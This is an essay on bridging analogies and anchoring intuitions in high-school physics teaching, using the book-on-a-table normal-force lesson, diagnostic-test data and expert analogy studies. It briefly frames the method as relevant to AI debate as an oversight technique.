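# Bridging Analogies and Anchoring Intuitions in Physics Teaching, and Their Use in AI Debate

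## The book on the table and why students get it wrong

Bridging analogies are a method of teaching ideas that students find hard to believe. The teacher starts from a case that students already judge correctly and moves through intermediate cases to the one they get wrong. Teachers and researchers in the United States developed the method in the 1980s for high school physics, and its standard example is a book lying on a table. The method may also be relevant to AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A debater with the right answer can face a judge whose first intuition is wrong, a problem physics teachers have long had with their students.

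Physicists say that a table pushes up on a book resting on it, but most students who have not yet taken physics disagree. John Clement, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts, asked 112 high school students taking chemistry or biology whether the table pushes up, and 76 per cent said no (Clement 1987, *Overcoming Students' Misconceptions in Physics*). Students usually explain that the table is only "in the way". They mean that it is a barrier that keeps the book from falling without having to exert any force (Clement 2013, *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change*).

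### The forces on the book

*Preconceptions in Mechanics* (Camp and Clement, 2010) gives beginners a starting definition of force as a push or a pull of one object on another. The weight of the book on the table is the Earth's gravitational pull on it, which is about 9.8 newtons (the unit of force) for a 1-kilogram book.

If the weight were the only force on the book, the book would speed up towards the floor. By Newton's second law, the net force on an object (all the forces on it added up, with their directions) equals its mass times its acceleration. The book isn't accelerating, so the net force on it is zero, which physicists call equilibrium. Something must therefore push up on the book with 9.8 newtons, and only the table can be doing so. Physicists call this push the normal force because it acts at right angles to the surface, and "normal" in geometry means "perpendicular".

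That argument gives a reason to believe in the push without explaining how a table could produce one. The instructor's guide to the University of Maryland's *ILD 3*, a lecture demonstration about a "springy desk", makes the same distinction and devotes the second half of the lesson to the mechanism, elasticity. The table bends and compresses a little under the book, and the more it deforms, the harder it pushes back. A physics text on the City University of New York's website uses the example of a bag of dog food on a card table, which visibly sags until its upward push equals the bag's weight. A solid oak table also sags, but too little to see.

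Students sometimes ask how the table "knows" how hard to push, especially when a feather and a football player are both on it. Camp and Clement suggest returning to the spring analogy. The football player deforms the table more than the feather does, so the table pushes harder on the player.

People often confuse two facts about the normal force. The first is that the table's push on the book equals the book's weight, because the book is at rest and nothing else is pressing on it. The second comes from Newton's third law, by which any object that exerts a force on another experiences an equal and opposite force from it. The third-law partner of the table's push on the book is the book's push on the table, not the book's weight. The weight is the Earth's pull on the book, and its partner is the book's pull on the Earth.

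To see that these really are different facts, put the table in a lift that accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared. Writing *N* for the normal force, *m* for the mass, *g* for the strength of gravity and *a* for the acceleration, the second law gives

*N* − *mg* = *ma*, so *N* = 1 × (9.8 + 2) = 11.8 newtons.

The weight is still 9.8 newtons, so the table now pushes up with more than the book's weight. The book pushes down on the table with exactly 11.8 newtons, the same force with which the table pushes up. These two third-law forces stayed equal when the book began to accelerate, even though the table's push no longer equaled the weight.

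Students who can do the calculations still get this wrong. The University of Maryland guide mentions the habit of writing *N* = *mg* in problems where it is false, and suggests that the habit may come from never having made sense of the normal force. Camp and Clement teach the issues in separate lessons. On the first day, the class discusses only whether the upward force exists, and the teacher postpones questions about its size. On the second day, the class studies the equal forces that two touching objects exert on each other, using a new problem in which a car pushes against a fire hydrant.

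### Why a table does not seem to push

Monash University's *Forces and motion*, a guide for Australian teachers, attributes the mistake to students connecting pushes and pulls with things that move or act, which leads them to conclude that a book at rest on a table has no forces on it at all. According to the guide, some students still think so in the last years of secondary school. *6.2.2.2 Forces*, on the Minnesota teaching site SciMathMN, summarises earlier research in similar terms, saying that students think "active" objects such as hands can exert forces but "passive" ones such as tables cannot.

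Brown and Clement (1987), in *Misconceptions Concerning Newton's Law of Action and Reaction*, suggest a deeper cause. They think many students treat force as a property of a single object, in an amount that depends on how heavy, fast or strong the object is. In physics, a force exists only between two objects. One student thought that a 40-pound steel block would push up on a 200-pound block resting on it, but not hard enough to stop the upper block from driving it into the ground. When asked about a 16-pound bowling ball hitting a 4-pound pin, none of the 50 students tested knew before their physics course that the ball and pin exert equal forces on each other, and 4 per cent knew it afterwards. Brown and Clement admit that a multiple-choice test cannot establish how a student reasons, but they had heard the same reasoning in interviews.

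An ordinary course can get most students to answer correctly that a surface pushes up on an object resting on it. The same test included a question similar to the one about the book on the table, about a floor lamp standing in the corner of a room. Before the course, 36 per cent of the students agreed that the floor pushes up on the lamp. After ordinary teaching, with no bridging analogies, 86 per cent did. They did much worse on a question about a mosquito resting on the Washington Monument, where the right answer was that each pushes on the other with equal force. Only 18 per cent got it right before the course and 50 per cent after. Some of the gap between the two questions is due to guessing, since the lamp question had two possible answers and the mosquito question had six. At the one school where Brown and Clement analysed confidence, the students who were still wrong at the end of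 the course were surer of their answers than those who had been wrong at the start.

A right answer is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Camp and Clement have students rate how much sense each answer makes from 1 to 5, and explain to the class that this is different from confidence. Many people are certain that a boomerang comes back to the thrower, but it makes no sense to them. Similarly, a student can accept that the table pushes up on the book because the teacher wants to hear it, even if it makes no sense to the student.

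### The vocabulary and where the method came from

A *preconception* is an idea about a subject that a student holds before instruction, whether right or wrong. A *misconception* is a student's idea that conflicts with the accepted scientific account. "The table is only in the way" is both. "A squashed spring pushes back" is a correct preconception.

A misconception can still be useful. Camp and Clement give the example of the belief that an object needs a steady force to keep moving at a steady speed. This conflicts with Newton's laws, but it works well enough for someone pushing a wheelbarrow, because friction always pushes the other way. Camp and Clement suspect that physicists with wheelbarrows think this way too. Nelmes (2011), in *Overcoming misconceptions*, a British thesis on bridging analogies, prefers the phrase "misplaced conceptions" for ideas that are right in some contexts and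 wrong in others.

An *analogy* uses a case the learner understands, the *base*, to draw conclusions about one the learner does not, the *target*. Here the target is the book on the table and the base is a hand pressing down on a spring. Clement uses the word *anchor* for a base that brings out a correct intuition.

The lesson about the book goes back to James Minstrell, an American physics teacher who in 1982 published an account of how to teach about objects at rest. He taught largely through questions and a few well-chosen examples, and pressed students to find a consistent explanation for why things stay where they are. According to SciMathMN, this can lead high school students to see that passive objects, like active ones, exert forces.

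Clement came to the problem through research on experts. In interviews where scientists solved problems aloud, Clement noticed that they often used analogies and had ways of checking whether an analogy held. Clement and Brown (1984), in *Using Analogical Reasoning to Deal with 'Deep' Misconceptions in Physics*, applied these techniques to teaching and presented evidence from a tutoring interview that the techniques helped. This pilot study proves little by itself, but it gave the Massachusetts group a reason to try the techniques in classrooms, where they combined them with Minstrell's lesson.

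The result was the curriculum *Preconceptions in Mechanics*, which first appeared in 1994. According to the acknowledgments in Camp and Clement's second edition, Clement proposed the bridging strategy, Minstrell designed the prototype of the book-on-the-table lesson, and David Brown ran the pilot tutoring. Three teachers, Charles Camp, Valerie Veneman and John Kudukey, tried the lessons in their classes. Every lesson went through at least three years of trials and two rounds of revision.

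Teachers in Britain can find the method in current lesson plans. STEM Learning's *Using bridging analogies to teach about balanced forces*, for pupils of about 11 to 14, adapts Minstrell's lesson and later work by Bryce and MacMillan. The plan is sensible except in its use of the term "reaction force". Its glossary defines this as the opposite of an "action force", which is the language of the third law, but the plan also uses it for the upward push that balances the book's weight. A pupil could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weight and the table's push are a third-law pair.

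### The prior knowledge paradox

Many education researchers hold that people build new knowledge out of what they already know, a view called constructivism. If so, a physics teacher should start from students' existing ideas. But researchers studying misconceptions have found that much of what students believe about forces is wrong. Clement calls this the prior knowledge paradox.

Clement argues that right and wrong intuitions coexist in the same student. In the 1987 survey, 76 per cent of the students denied that a table pushes up on a book, but 96 per cent agreed that a spring pushes up on the hand pressing it, so at least 72 per cent must have given both answers. To a physicist these answers contradict each other, since a table is a very stiff spring. To explain why the students did not notice the conflict, Clement (1987) uses an idea from Andrea diSessa, another researcher on intuitive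 physics. In diSessa's account, a beginner's knowledge comes in much smaller pieces than a physicist's, and each piece becomes active only in certain contexts. A spring and a table bring different pieces to mind. A teacher can then use the student's correct intuition about the spring to change the student's mind about the table.

This puts Clement partly on the side of the critics of misconceptions research. In the best-known critique, *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) object to the view that students learn by swapping a wrong idea for the right one when a teacher confronts it. They ask what students could build the new idea from if their existing ideas are nothing but errors. They also argue that confrontation cannot explain why a student would choose the scientific idea, since the student needs standards for judging between the two ideas and must have got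 those standards from somewhere. And they worry that students will take confrontation to mean that their whole effort to make sense of the world has failed.

I think this is persuasive as a criticism of pure replacement, but it touches bridging analogies much less.

In two footnotes, Smith and colleagues name Clement, Brown and Minstrell among the few researchers who give students' prior ideas a productive role. They also cite Clement's finding that students shift between a correct and a flawed approach within a single problem, which is hard to explain if the correct idea simply replaces the flawed one.

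Some disagreement remains, because Clement looks for a correct intuition to set against the misconception, while Smith and colleagues hold that the misconception itself usually grows out of useful knowledge. DiSessa asked graduate students with no physics training why a bicycle's frame does not fall to the ground. They looked for a path of support from the ground up to the frame, and often began with the spokes directly below the hub. Many dropped that idea when they heard that those spokes are under tension and so pull the hub down. The students were reasoning causally, and the same notion of support explains why a scale under a pile of books registers each new book on top.

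On this view, "in the way" is half right. The student understands that the table keeps the book from falling, but has not yet connected holding something up with pushing on it. Camp and Clement would accept much of this. They do not try to eliminate every misconception, and they tell teachers never to criticise one as foolish.

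## What makes an intuition a usable starting point

Clement's solution to the prior knowledge paradox depends on finding intuitions that are already correct. *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge* (Stephens and Clement, 2008) defines an anchor as a preconception that many students hold, that roughly agrees with accepted physics, and that seems self-evident to them, meaning that they believe it without needing an explanation or the word of an authority.

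They illustrate the definition with a composite of several students from their group's classrooms. Like most of the students in Clement's 1987 survey, this one accepts that a spring pushes but not that a table does, and explains that the spring "wants to be in a different position". The explanation is loose as physics, since springs don't want anything, but "roughly agrees" allows for that. The prediction is correct, and the reason is close to the right one, because a compressed spring does push towards its uncompressed length.

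The same student says that the hand on the spring is nothing like the book on the table. The spring still counts as an anchor, because the definition covers only what the student believes about the spring.

The condition about authority rules out correct answers that students give only because the teacher told them so. Memorising "every action has an equal and opposite reaction" doesn't give a student a picture of a spring pushing back to compare with the table.

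Stephens and Clement use "anchor" both for an intuition and for the case that brings it out. For example, a hand pressing on a bed spring is a case that brings out the intuition that springy things push back when squashed. The difference matters when students get a question about the case wrong, because they may lack the intuition, or they may have it but the case didn't bring it to mind. A teacher who assumes that they lack it won't try a better case, which might have worked.

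A case can also be an anchor for one student but not for another. A tutor can use whatever their one student finds obvious, but a teacher with thirty students needs a case that works for most of them. The Massachusetts group set the threshold at about 70 per cent, so a case that meets it can still leave up to nine of the thirty without an anchor.

### The 1989 diagnostic test

Clement, Brown and Zietsman (1989), in *Not all preconceptions are misconceptions*, searched for anchors by giving students a diagnostic test before any teaching on the subject. Students chose an answer to each question and rated their confidence in it. A case counted as an anchor for a student who answered correctly with confidence above a set score, and as an anchor for the group if about 70 per cent of the students did so. Stephens and Clement report many of the results but not the number of students or the score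 required, so differences of a few percentage points between cases are not worth interpreting.

Five of the questions matter most for what follows.

- Hand on spring: a hand pushes down on a spring. Does the spring push back?
- Fist and wall: you hit a brick wall as hard as you can. Does the wall exert a force on your fist?
- Strongman and log: a criminal makes a strongman choose between two railway cars, one moving and one standing still, which are about to collide. The other car carries a log, which will meet the strongman's chest head-on. Both cars weigh one ton and are free to roll. Would the chest feel more force on the moving car, more on the stationary one, or the same on both?
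- Carts with a spring between them: two identical carts squeeze a spring that is attached to neither. The correct answer is that the forces on the carts are equal.
- Carts with a spring on only one: the carts are again identical, but the spring is attached to one of them. The forces are still equal.

| Case | Correct | Correct and confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on spring | 93% | 80% |
| Fist and wall | 40% | 22% |
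| Strongman and log | 53% | 43% |
| Carts with a spring between them | 96% | 83% |
| Carts with a spring on only one | 32% | 23% |

Only the hand on the spring and the carts with a spring between them pass the 70 per cent mark. Students scored 40 per cent on the fist question, which offered two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The wrong option added that the wall is "just in the way", which puts the misconception in the students' own words and may have attracted some who were unsure.

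Of the students who were right about the spring, 86 per cent also rated themselves confident, compared with only 55 per cent of those who were right about the fist. Many of the 40 per cent who were right about the fist may therefore have been guessing.

A correct answer that a student is unsure of makes a poor anchor, because the student will soon have to weigh it against a misconception, and students often hold misconceptions with great confidence. *Analyzing the Use of Teaching Strategies in a Model Based Curriculum* (Stephens and Clement, 2007) treats conviction and accuracy as separate requirements. Conviction means that most students feel sure how the quantities in the case are related, "whether they are correct or not". A case is a candidate for an anchor if many students are both sure and right about it. For a target, Stephens and Clement recommend a case where students' predictions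 show a known misconception, ideally only one at a time.

The diagnostic test measures only part of what the definition requires. As with the boomerang, a student can be sure of an answer that makes no sense to them. Testing students before instruction reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The test also can't show whether an intuition will help with the target, and some of the cases that passed were useless in lessons.

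### Why experts choose badly

Clement, Brown and Zietsman had wrongly expected the fist to be a strong anchor. A 2011 blog post on physics education, *Clement on embodied examples that don't work*, quotes the passage in which they describe two other wrong guesses.

One example was a 30-pound dictionary resting on an outstretched hand. The researchers expected students to recognise the upward force here more readily than when a hand presses on a spring, because the person holding the dictionary exerts the force and can feel the effort. They thought the spring was a good candidate but had reservations about it. The spring turned out to be an anchor for 80 per cent of the students and the dictionary for 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that this may be because a spring visibly moves up when the hand is taken away, while it is less obvious that a hand would rise if someone removed the book.

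The other wrong guess surprised them more. An earlier question on the test asked simply whether a log exerts a force on the chest of Mr. T, a muscular American television actor. They predicted a solid anchor, since students could easily put themselves in Mr. T's place. It was an anchor for only 53 per cent, and 30 per cent of the students answered, some of them without much confidence, that the log exerts no force at all. (The 53 per cent in the table is a different figure. It is the share who correctly answered the harder question about the two railway cars, whether or not they were confident.)

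The researchers had spent years studying what students believe about forces, and they still misjudged which cases students would find obvious. To a physicist, the hand on the spring and the fist on the wall are the same case, because in both one object presses on another, which pushes back. But 80 per cent of the students were right and confident about the spring, and only 22 per cent were about the wall. Someone who has learned the principle sees it in both cases, so it is hard for them to tell by introspection which one a beginner would find convincing.

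Stephens and Clement conclude that lesson designers have to test the starting case on students. They suggest that this may eventually help explain why studies of analogies in teaching have had mixed results. If a researcher picks a starting case that seems obvious to them but not to the class, the lesson can fail even though analogy is a good way to teach the subject.

The failed guesses (the fist, the dictionary and the log) all put the student's body, or a body the student can identify with, into the scene. This struck the blog post's writer because their own project used "embodied" activities, in which students learn physics partly through their bodies. Imagining how a force feels evidently does not lead every student to believe that the object touching them is exerting one. Someone who punches a wall can expect it to hurt and still think the wall merely stopped the fist.

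### Anchors that break and anchors that do not travel

The carts with a spring squeezed between them have the highest score in the table, but this case turned out to be a bad anchor. Stephens and Clement call such a case brittle, meaning that a very small change to it tends to change the intuition it brings out. When the spring is attached to one of the carts, the share of correct answers falls from 96 per cent to 32. If the same students answered both questions, at least 64 per cent of them got the first right and the second wrong.

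Attaching the spring to one of the carts doesn't change the correct answer. If the spring is counted as part of that cart, the two carts still push on each other equally, by Newton's third law. Students who understood why the forces were equal in the first case would have had no reason to change their minds.

The students most likely answered the first question by symmetry. When two identical carts squeeze a spring that belongs to neither, nothing distinguishes one cart from the other, so the forces must be equal. This reasoning is sound, and physicists use it too, but it doesn't require any belief about how objects push on each other. Attaching the spring to one cart breaks the symmetry, so the argument no longer applies. A student who thinks of force as something a single object possesses, as Brown and Clement found many do, can then think the cart with the spring has more force. Stephens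 and Clement therefore advise against anchors that rely on symmetry.

Brittleness is easy to miss on a test because a brittle case can still meet the requirements for correctness and confidence. A teacher has to change the case slightly and ask again to detect it.

The case of the strongman and the log failed in another way. It scored badly at first, but the researchers hoped it would become usable midway through the course, after other lessons had raised the share of correct answers. When they tried it in tutoring, one student strongly believed that the strongman's chest would feel the same force on either car, but still could not apply this to a collision between two identical lifeless objects. The trial comes from the work reported in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning* (Brown and Clement, 1989), which is based on four tutoring case studies, two of which produced noticeable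 change in the student. Brown and Clement's first condition for success is that the student has a "usable" anchoring conception, which evidently requires more than a correct belief held with confidence.

One student is weak evidence, but the failure is unsurprising given how the log problem is worded. The problem compares the force on one chest in two different collisions, while the target compares the forces on two objects in a single collision. The force on the strongman's chest is the same whichever car he is on, because it depends on how fast the cars approach each other, and that speed does not depend on which one is moving. A student can see this without having a view on whether the force on the log equals the force on the chest, which is what the third law is about. When the colliding objects are identical, a student could get from one comparison to the other by imagining the objects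 swapping roles, but nothing in the log problem suggests this extra step.

Stephens and Clement give a different explanation, that the log problem contains nothing students can picture producing the force. Both could be true.

### Stephens and Clement's criteria

Stephens and Clement drew on cases like these to develop criteria for choosing anchors. The five main ones are validity, conviction, imageability, transferability and explanatory potential.

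The diagnostic test measures validity and conviction. A case is valid if students' predictions about it are likely to agree with accepted physics, and it has conviction if most students are intuitively confident in their predictions.

Imageability means that the case is concrete and that students can imagine seeing or feeling it. Other advice on the list is meant to make a case easier to imagine. The designer should keep it simple, draw on what students know from touch, and perhaps add a marker, a visible feature that makes a difference in some quantity easy to notice. Students should be able to run the case in their heads and see what happens next. In their 2007 paper, Stephens and Clement explain that this is how an anchor produces a prediction. The student imagines pressing the spring, remembers how that feels, and expects it to push back, without recalling a rule.

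Transferability means that students can carry their intuition from the anchor to the target. It includes the warning against brittle cases. It is the hardest of the five criteria to judge in advance, and Stephens and Clement relied on tutoring interviews to decide that the hand on the spring satisfies it. But they say students do not see on their own that the spring and the table behave alike, so the spring needs bridging cases before it can help students understand the table.

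The last criterion, explanatory potential, applies to anchors meant to lead students to an explanatory model, a picture of the hidden mechanism behind a system's behavior. Such an anchor should contain a causal agent, something students can see as producing the force, and students should be able to imitate the agent's action with their own muscles. The anchor should also make visible some part of the cause that is normally invisible in the target. The spring meets all three requirements because it pushes back when pressed, anyone can act out the pushing, and its shortening is a visible version of the tiny compression of a table under a book. A brick wall, by contrast, gives students no idea how it could push on anything.

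Some anchors have to be developed in class before teachers can use them. CASTLE, an American electricity curriculum, uses air pressure as an analogy for voltage, and its teachers first try to strengthen and clarify students' mental picture of air. *Preconceptions in Mechanics* does something similar for relative motion, with students spending the first day building up a picture of someone running along a moving railway flatcar. This fits awkwardly with defining an anchor as something that needs no explanation. The more teaching a starting case requires, the less it rests on what students already believed.

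### Rebuilding the log case

Stephens and Clement use the criteria to show how to turn the failed log problem into a successful anchor from the curriculum's unit on Newton's third law. In that anchor, two hands push towards each other on two springs with a thin board between them. The left hand moves while the right hand stays still, and students decide which hand experiences the greater force.

The log problem has no visible causal agent, but adding a spring to one of the railway cars does not help on its own. The result is close to the problem of two carts with a spring on only one of them, which scored lower on the test than the log problem.

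If both cars carry a spring and identical loads, students probably find the case easy, judging by their response to carts with a spring squeezed between them. But the intuition relies on symmetry, so it easily fails when the cars differ. The curriculum uses this kind of case as a bridge rather than as the anchor.

Replacing the carts with the students' own hands, pressing on a single spring, adds the sense of touch. The spring also moves, whereas in the cart questions it was already compressed. However, teachers using the curriculum found that students who were right about two moving hands had trouble extending the idea to a case where only one hand moves.

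To deal with this, the designer finally replaces the single spring with two, puts the thin board between them as a marker, and has one hand stay still. The case is no longer symmetric, so instead of just noticing that the two sides are alike, students can get the answer by watching the board, whose position shows that both springs shorten by the same amount.

Some numbers make clear what the class sees. A spring that obeys Hooke's law pushes back with a force

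*F* = *kx*,

where *k* is the spring's stiffness and *x* is how much it has shortened. Let both springs have a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and let the left hand move 10 centimetres towards the right hand. The board ends up 5 centimetres from where it started. The left spring is 5 centimetres shorter, because one end moved 10 centimetres and the other end moved 5. The right spring is also 5 centimetres shorter, because one end moved 5 centimetres and the other did not move. Each spring therefore pushes on its hand with 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons. The hand that did all the moving experiences no more force than the hand that did none.

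While the board is speeding up, the forces on its two sides differ slightly. By Newton's second law, the difference equals the board's mass times its acceleration. For a 50-gram board accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, that is 0.05 newtons. The board is made thin and light to keep the difference too small for anyone in a classroom to notice.

Stephens and Clement count five changes: the spring, the hands, the movement of the spring, the board and the stationary hand. They leave out a sixth, which is the comparison students are asked to make. In the log problem, students compared what happens to one body in two collisions, while in the rebuilt case they compare two bodies in a single event, as they do in the target. Some of the improvement may come from asking for the right comparison, in which case the springs and the board account for less of it.

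### Rebuilding the fist case

The curriculum changed the fist-and-wall example in a similar way. A person pushes horizontally on a board attached by a spring to a wall, and students compare the force of the hand on the board with the force of the spring on the board. The teacher asks what would happen to the board if one force were larger, and students can work out that it would start to move. Since the board stays still, the forces must be equal.

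The spring is the causal agent that the wall lacked, and the board is again the marker. The original question was only whether the wall exerts a force, but the class uses the rebuilt case to establish that two forces are equal, as a step toward the case of the car pushing against the fire hydrant.

A careful student might object that this case doesn't demonstrate the third law. The hand's push and the spring's push both act on the board, so they are not a third-law pair, and they are equal because the board is at rest. The objection is correct, but the case still helps because the board can be as light as one likes. As its mass approaches zero, so does any difference between the forces on its two sides, even while it is accelerating. With no board, the hand and the spring push directly on each other, and those two forces are a third-law pair.

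While going through the curriculum, Stephens and Clement happened to notice that the hand on the spring reappeared, alone or as part of another anchor, in several lessons on the third law. By the time students see the two springs and the board, they may have been thinking about springs for weeks, so it is hard to tell how well each anchor would work by itself, even though classes that used the anchors made much larger gains than comparison classes.

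### How far to trust the criteria

Stephens and Clement rate the hand on the spring as satisfying nearly every item on their list, and the two rebuilt anchors as satisfying most of them. This supports the list less than it appears to, because a list made partly from successful cases will naturally fit those cases. They began with strategies from studies of how experts think and suggestions from the curriculum's writers, then added features shared by the anchors that had gone with the largest gains in class.

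The failed cases are a better test, but there are only two, and Stephens and Clement already knew both had failed when rating them. The evidence of improvement is also uneven, because the fist and the log failed on a diagnostic test that never included the anchors that replaced them. The evidence that students are right and confident about the two hands and the board comes from videotapes of lessons, which cannot be compared exactly with a score of 43 per cent.

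The ratings still help show which criteria matter. Ease of imagining cannot separate good anchors from bad ones, since Stephens and Clement also rate the fist and the log as imageable. Simplicity does not separate them either, since they think the log problem may be simple enough but mark down the two springs and the board as more complicated. They also suspect that the springs and board may be hard to simulate mentally without a demonstration. A marker is optional, because the hand on the spring has none.

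The remaining candidate is the causal agent, which all three successful anchors have and both failures lack. Stephens and Clement suggest that it may make a case more convincing and easier to transfer. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a visible spring is not enough. In the example where only one cart had a spring, the spring was in plain view, yet just 23 per cent of the students were both right and confident.

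A proper trial would use the list to predict which new cases will work before any student has seen them. Stephens and Clement hope others will use it to make such predictions and design new anchors. They expect it to weed out many bad candidates, but do not offer it as a replacement for trying the rest on students.

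## How intermediate cases carry an intuition to the hard case

Students already believe that a spring pushes back when pressed, and bridging cases have to lead them to believe the same of the target, a table. Stephens and Clement give two rules for choosing these cases. Each case should share more features with the target than the one before it, and students should be able to apply what they believe about one case to the next.

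### From the spring to the table

According to Clement, the lesson about the book starts with a hand pressing on a spring, moves to two bridging cases (a book on a foam pad and a book on a thin flexible board), and ends with the book on the table.

The step from the spring to the foam changes two things at once. A book replaces the hand, so the downward push now comes from a weight instead of someone's muscles, and foam, which has no visible springs, replaces the coil. But the foam still squashes under the load, as the spring did, and recovers when the load comes off. A tutor whose student doesn't accept this step could split it by first putting the book on the spring.

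In the next case, the book still rests on a support that visibly changes shape, but this support bends instead of squashing and looks much more like a piece of furniture.

The last step, from the board to the table, changes only how far the support bends. Students still find this step hard because the movement becomes too small to see. It helps to imagine the board getting thicker and bending less and less until it is roughly a tabletop.

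Hooke's law, with *k* again for stiffness, gives the distance *x* that each support yields before its push balances the book's weight:

*kx* = *mg*, which gives *x* = *mg*/*k*.

For the 1-kilogram book, with illustrative values for the stiffness, the chain looks like this.

| Case | Stiffness (newtons per metre) | How far the support gives | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand pressing on a spring with 9.8 newtons | 200 | 4.9 cm | 9.8 newtons |
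| Book on foam | 1,000 | 9.8 mm | 9.8 newtons |
| Book on a thin board | 5,000 | 2 mm | 9.8 newtons |
| Book on a table | 1,000,000 | 0.01 mm | 9.8 newtons |

From the first row of the table to the last, the distance the support compresses shrinks by a factor of 5,000, while the upward push stays the same. A support that is twice as stiff compresses half as far, so the product *kx* doesn't change. Real foam doesn't follow Hooke's law very closely, but this affects only how far it compresses, since the push has to balance the weight in any case. The chain of cases is sound because the students' question, whether the support pushes up, has the same answer in each one.

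The formula also shows how a sensible student can accept that a spring pushes back but deny that a table does. Someone who thinks of the table as perfectly rigid is in effect setting *x* to zero, and a spring that hasn't shortened doesn't push. The student reasons fairly from what they know about springs, but is wrong about the value of *x*, which is about a hundredth of a millimetre rather than zero.

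### How experts check an analogy

Clement got the idea of bridging from watching experts use it to check their own reasoning. For the 1986 paper *Methods for Evaluating the Validity of Hypothesized Analogies*, Clement recorded ten professors and advanced graduate students in technical fields thinking aloud about an unfamiliar problem, some for as long as 90 minutes. Eight of the ten came up with at least one analogy without prompting. The group produced 38 analogies, of which 31 played a part in finding or checking a solution. The experts sometimes decided that an analogy was no use.

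Reasoning by analogy requires confidence in both the base case and its relation to the target. Someone who uses a lever to understand a wheel must believe that a long lever needs less force and also that a wheel works like a lever. An expert can be certain of the first and still doubt the second. Most students are in the same position with the spring and the table, so more evidence about springs won't help them.

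Bridging is a way of testing the relation. If A is the target and B is the base, the procedure has four steps.

1. Think of an intermediate case, C, that shares important features with both A and B.
2. Ask whether A is analogous to C.
3. Ask whether C is analogous to B, with respect to the same relationships.
4. If the answer to both questions is a confident yes, treat this as evidence that A is analogous to B.

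If either half of the comparison still looks doubtful, the person can add another intermediate case to it. The lesson on the book does this by using a book on foam and a book on a board as cases between the spring and the table.

Clement describes two other tests. One is matching key features, in which the person picks out the features that matter for how each system behaves and compares them one by one. The other is looking for a conserving transformation, a change that turns one case into the other without altering the relationship in question. *Analogical Reasoning via Imagery* (Clement, 2009) takes the standard example, finding the area of a parallelogram, from the psychologist Max Wertheimer. Cutting off one slanted end and moving it to the other end turns the parallelogram into a rectangle with the same area.

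Someone using a conserving transformation only has to show that a single change makes no difference. This can be much less work than matching features, which requires showing that the similarities between two cases are important enough to support the conclusion. Making a support gradually stiffer is a conserving transformation because it conserves the upward push on the book.

### Pushing a wheel up a hill

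In one problem, Clement asked experts whether it is easier to roll a heavy wheel up a slope by pushing at the top of the wheel or at the height of the axle, parallel to the slope in both cases.

One expert, a mathematician, compared the wheel to a heavy lever hinged to the slope at its lower end. It takes less force to tip the lever by pushing near the top, so the wheel should be easier to push at the top too. This is correct, because the top of the wheel is twice as far from the ground as the axle is, so half the force is enough to keep the wheel from rolling back.

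Matching key features then revealed a problem, because the lever's hinge stays in one place but the point where the wheel touches the ground moves up the hill. To address this, the expert imagined a wheel with spokes and no rim. The spoke touching the ground is plainly a lever, and a rimless wheel with enough spokes rolls much like an ordinary one. This made the moving hinge less of a worry, and it is in fact harmless. As long as the wheel doesn't slip, the part touching the ground is momentarily at rest, and the whole wheel pivots about it until the next part touches down.

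A second mathematician began with conserving transformations, which here means changes that don't affect which push is easier. They tilted the hill until it was nearly vertical and added gear teeth to the wheel and the slope so the wheel couldn't slip. Clement points out that the tilt would matter if the problem were about eating dinner at a sloping table. On a vertical cliff, the wheel started to look like a pulley. The teeth on the cliff hold up one side and the person pulls on the other, so a 10-pound wheel needs a pull of only 5 pounds.

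This expert also had a doubt, because a pulley's rope wraps around the wheel and presses on it at many points, while a hand pushes at only one. The bridge was a rope tied to a single gear tooth at the top of the wheel. After considering this case, the expert decided that "the pulley doesn't look so bad after all".

Bridging replaces one doubtful analogy with two new ones that both need checking, a drawback Clement raises in the 2009 paper. Clement answers that the case on each side is similar enough to the bridge for the other tests to work. For example, it is hard to tell whether a hand on a wheel is equivalent to a rope around a pulley, but much easier to compare the hand with a rope tied to one tooth, and then that rope with one that goes all the way round.

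Clement thinks the experts often made these comparisons by imagining both systems in motion and noticing whether they behaved alike. The second mathematician held out both hands as if pulling a rope, and talked about whether the wheel "feels like" a pulley. These gestures and remarks are indirect evidence of what someone is imagining, and they come from case studies of two people. But they suggest why a bridge might work for a student who knows no physics. If the comparison takes place in the imagination, it doesn't depend on knowing the principle that makes the two cases alike.

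### A doughnut with corners

Another expert had to work out the volume of a doughnut without using calculus. The expert guessed that the doughnut has the same volume as a straight cylinder that is equally thick and as long as the circle running through the middle of the dough. The expert was only "70% sure" of this. Straightening a ring shortens its outer edge and stretches its inner one, and it isn't obvious that the two effects cancel.

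The expert then imagined a square doughnut made of four straight tubes with slanted ends, which can be joined end to end to form one long cylinder. A slanted cut takes off as much on one side of the tube as it leaves on the other, so the volume is exactly the area of the cross-section times the length along the middle. The expert's confidence in the original guess rose to 85 per cent. The same reasoning worked for a hexagonal doughnut, and the expert's confidence rose to 100 per cent.

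Suppose the tube has a radius of 1 centimetre, which makes its cross-section 3.14 square centimetres, and the circle through the middle has a radius of 5 centimetres. A square drawn around that circle has a perimeter of 40 centimetres, a hexagon 34.6, and the circle itself 31.4. Multiplying by the cross-section gives volumes of about 126, 109 and 99 cubic centimetres. The volume falls as the corners get blunter, but the rule for calculating it stays the same. For a round doughnut with tube radius *r* and central radius *R*, the rule gives

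*V* = π*r*² × 2π*R*,

which is the exact answer.

The expert had better grounds for complete certainty than two polygons that happened to fit, because the argument about slanted cuts works for any number of sides. Since a doughnut with enough sides is as close to round as anyone likes, the chain of cases becomes the outline of a proof, though few chains can be completed in this way.

### The coil that twists

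The ten experts worked on a problem about a weight hanging from a spring. Someone replaces the spring with another made of the same wire and with the same number of coils, but the coils are twice as wide. Does the new spring stretch more? All ten favoured the correct answer, that it does, but explaining why is much harder.

The mathematician who had thought of the rimless wheel began by imagining the spring unwound into a straight rod. If a rod is fixed at one end and a weight hangs from the other, a long rod bends more than a short one. A wider coil contains more wire, so it should stretch more. This answer was right, and the mathematician was 95 per cent confident in it.

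But a bending rod slopes more and more steeply towards its free end. If the wire in a spring bent in the same way, the slope would build up from coil to coil, and the coils at the bottom would be further apart than those at the top, whereas real springs stretch evenly. Clement (2017) reports in *Four Levels of Scientific Modeling Practices in Expert Learning* that several other experts who thought of the rod never made this criticism.

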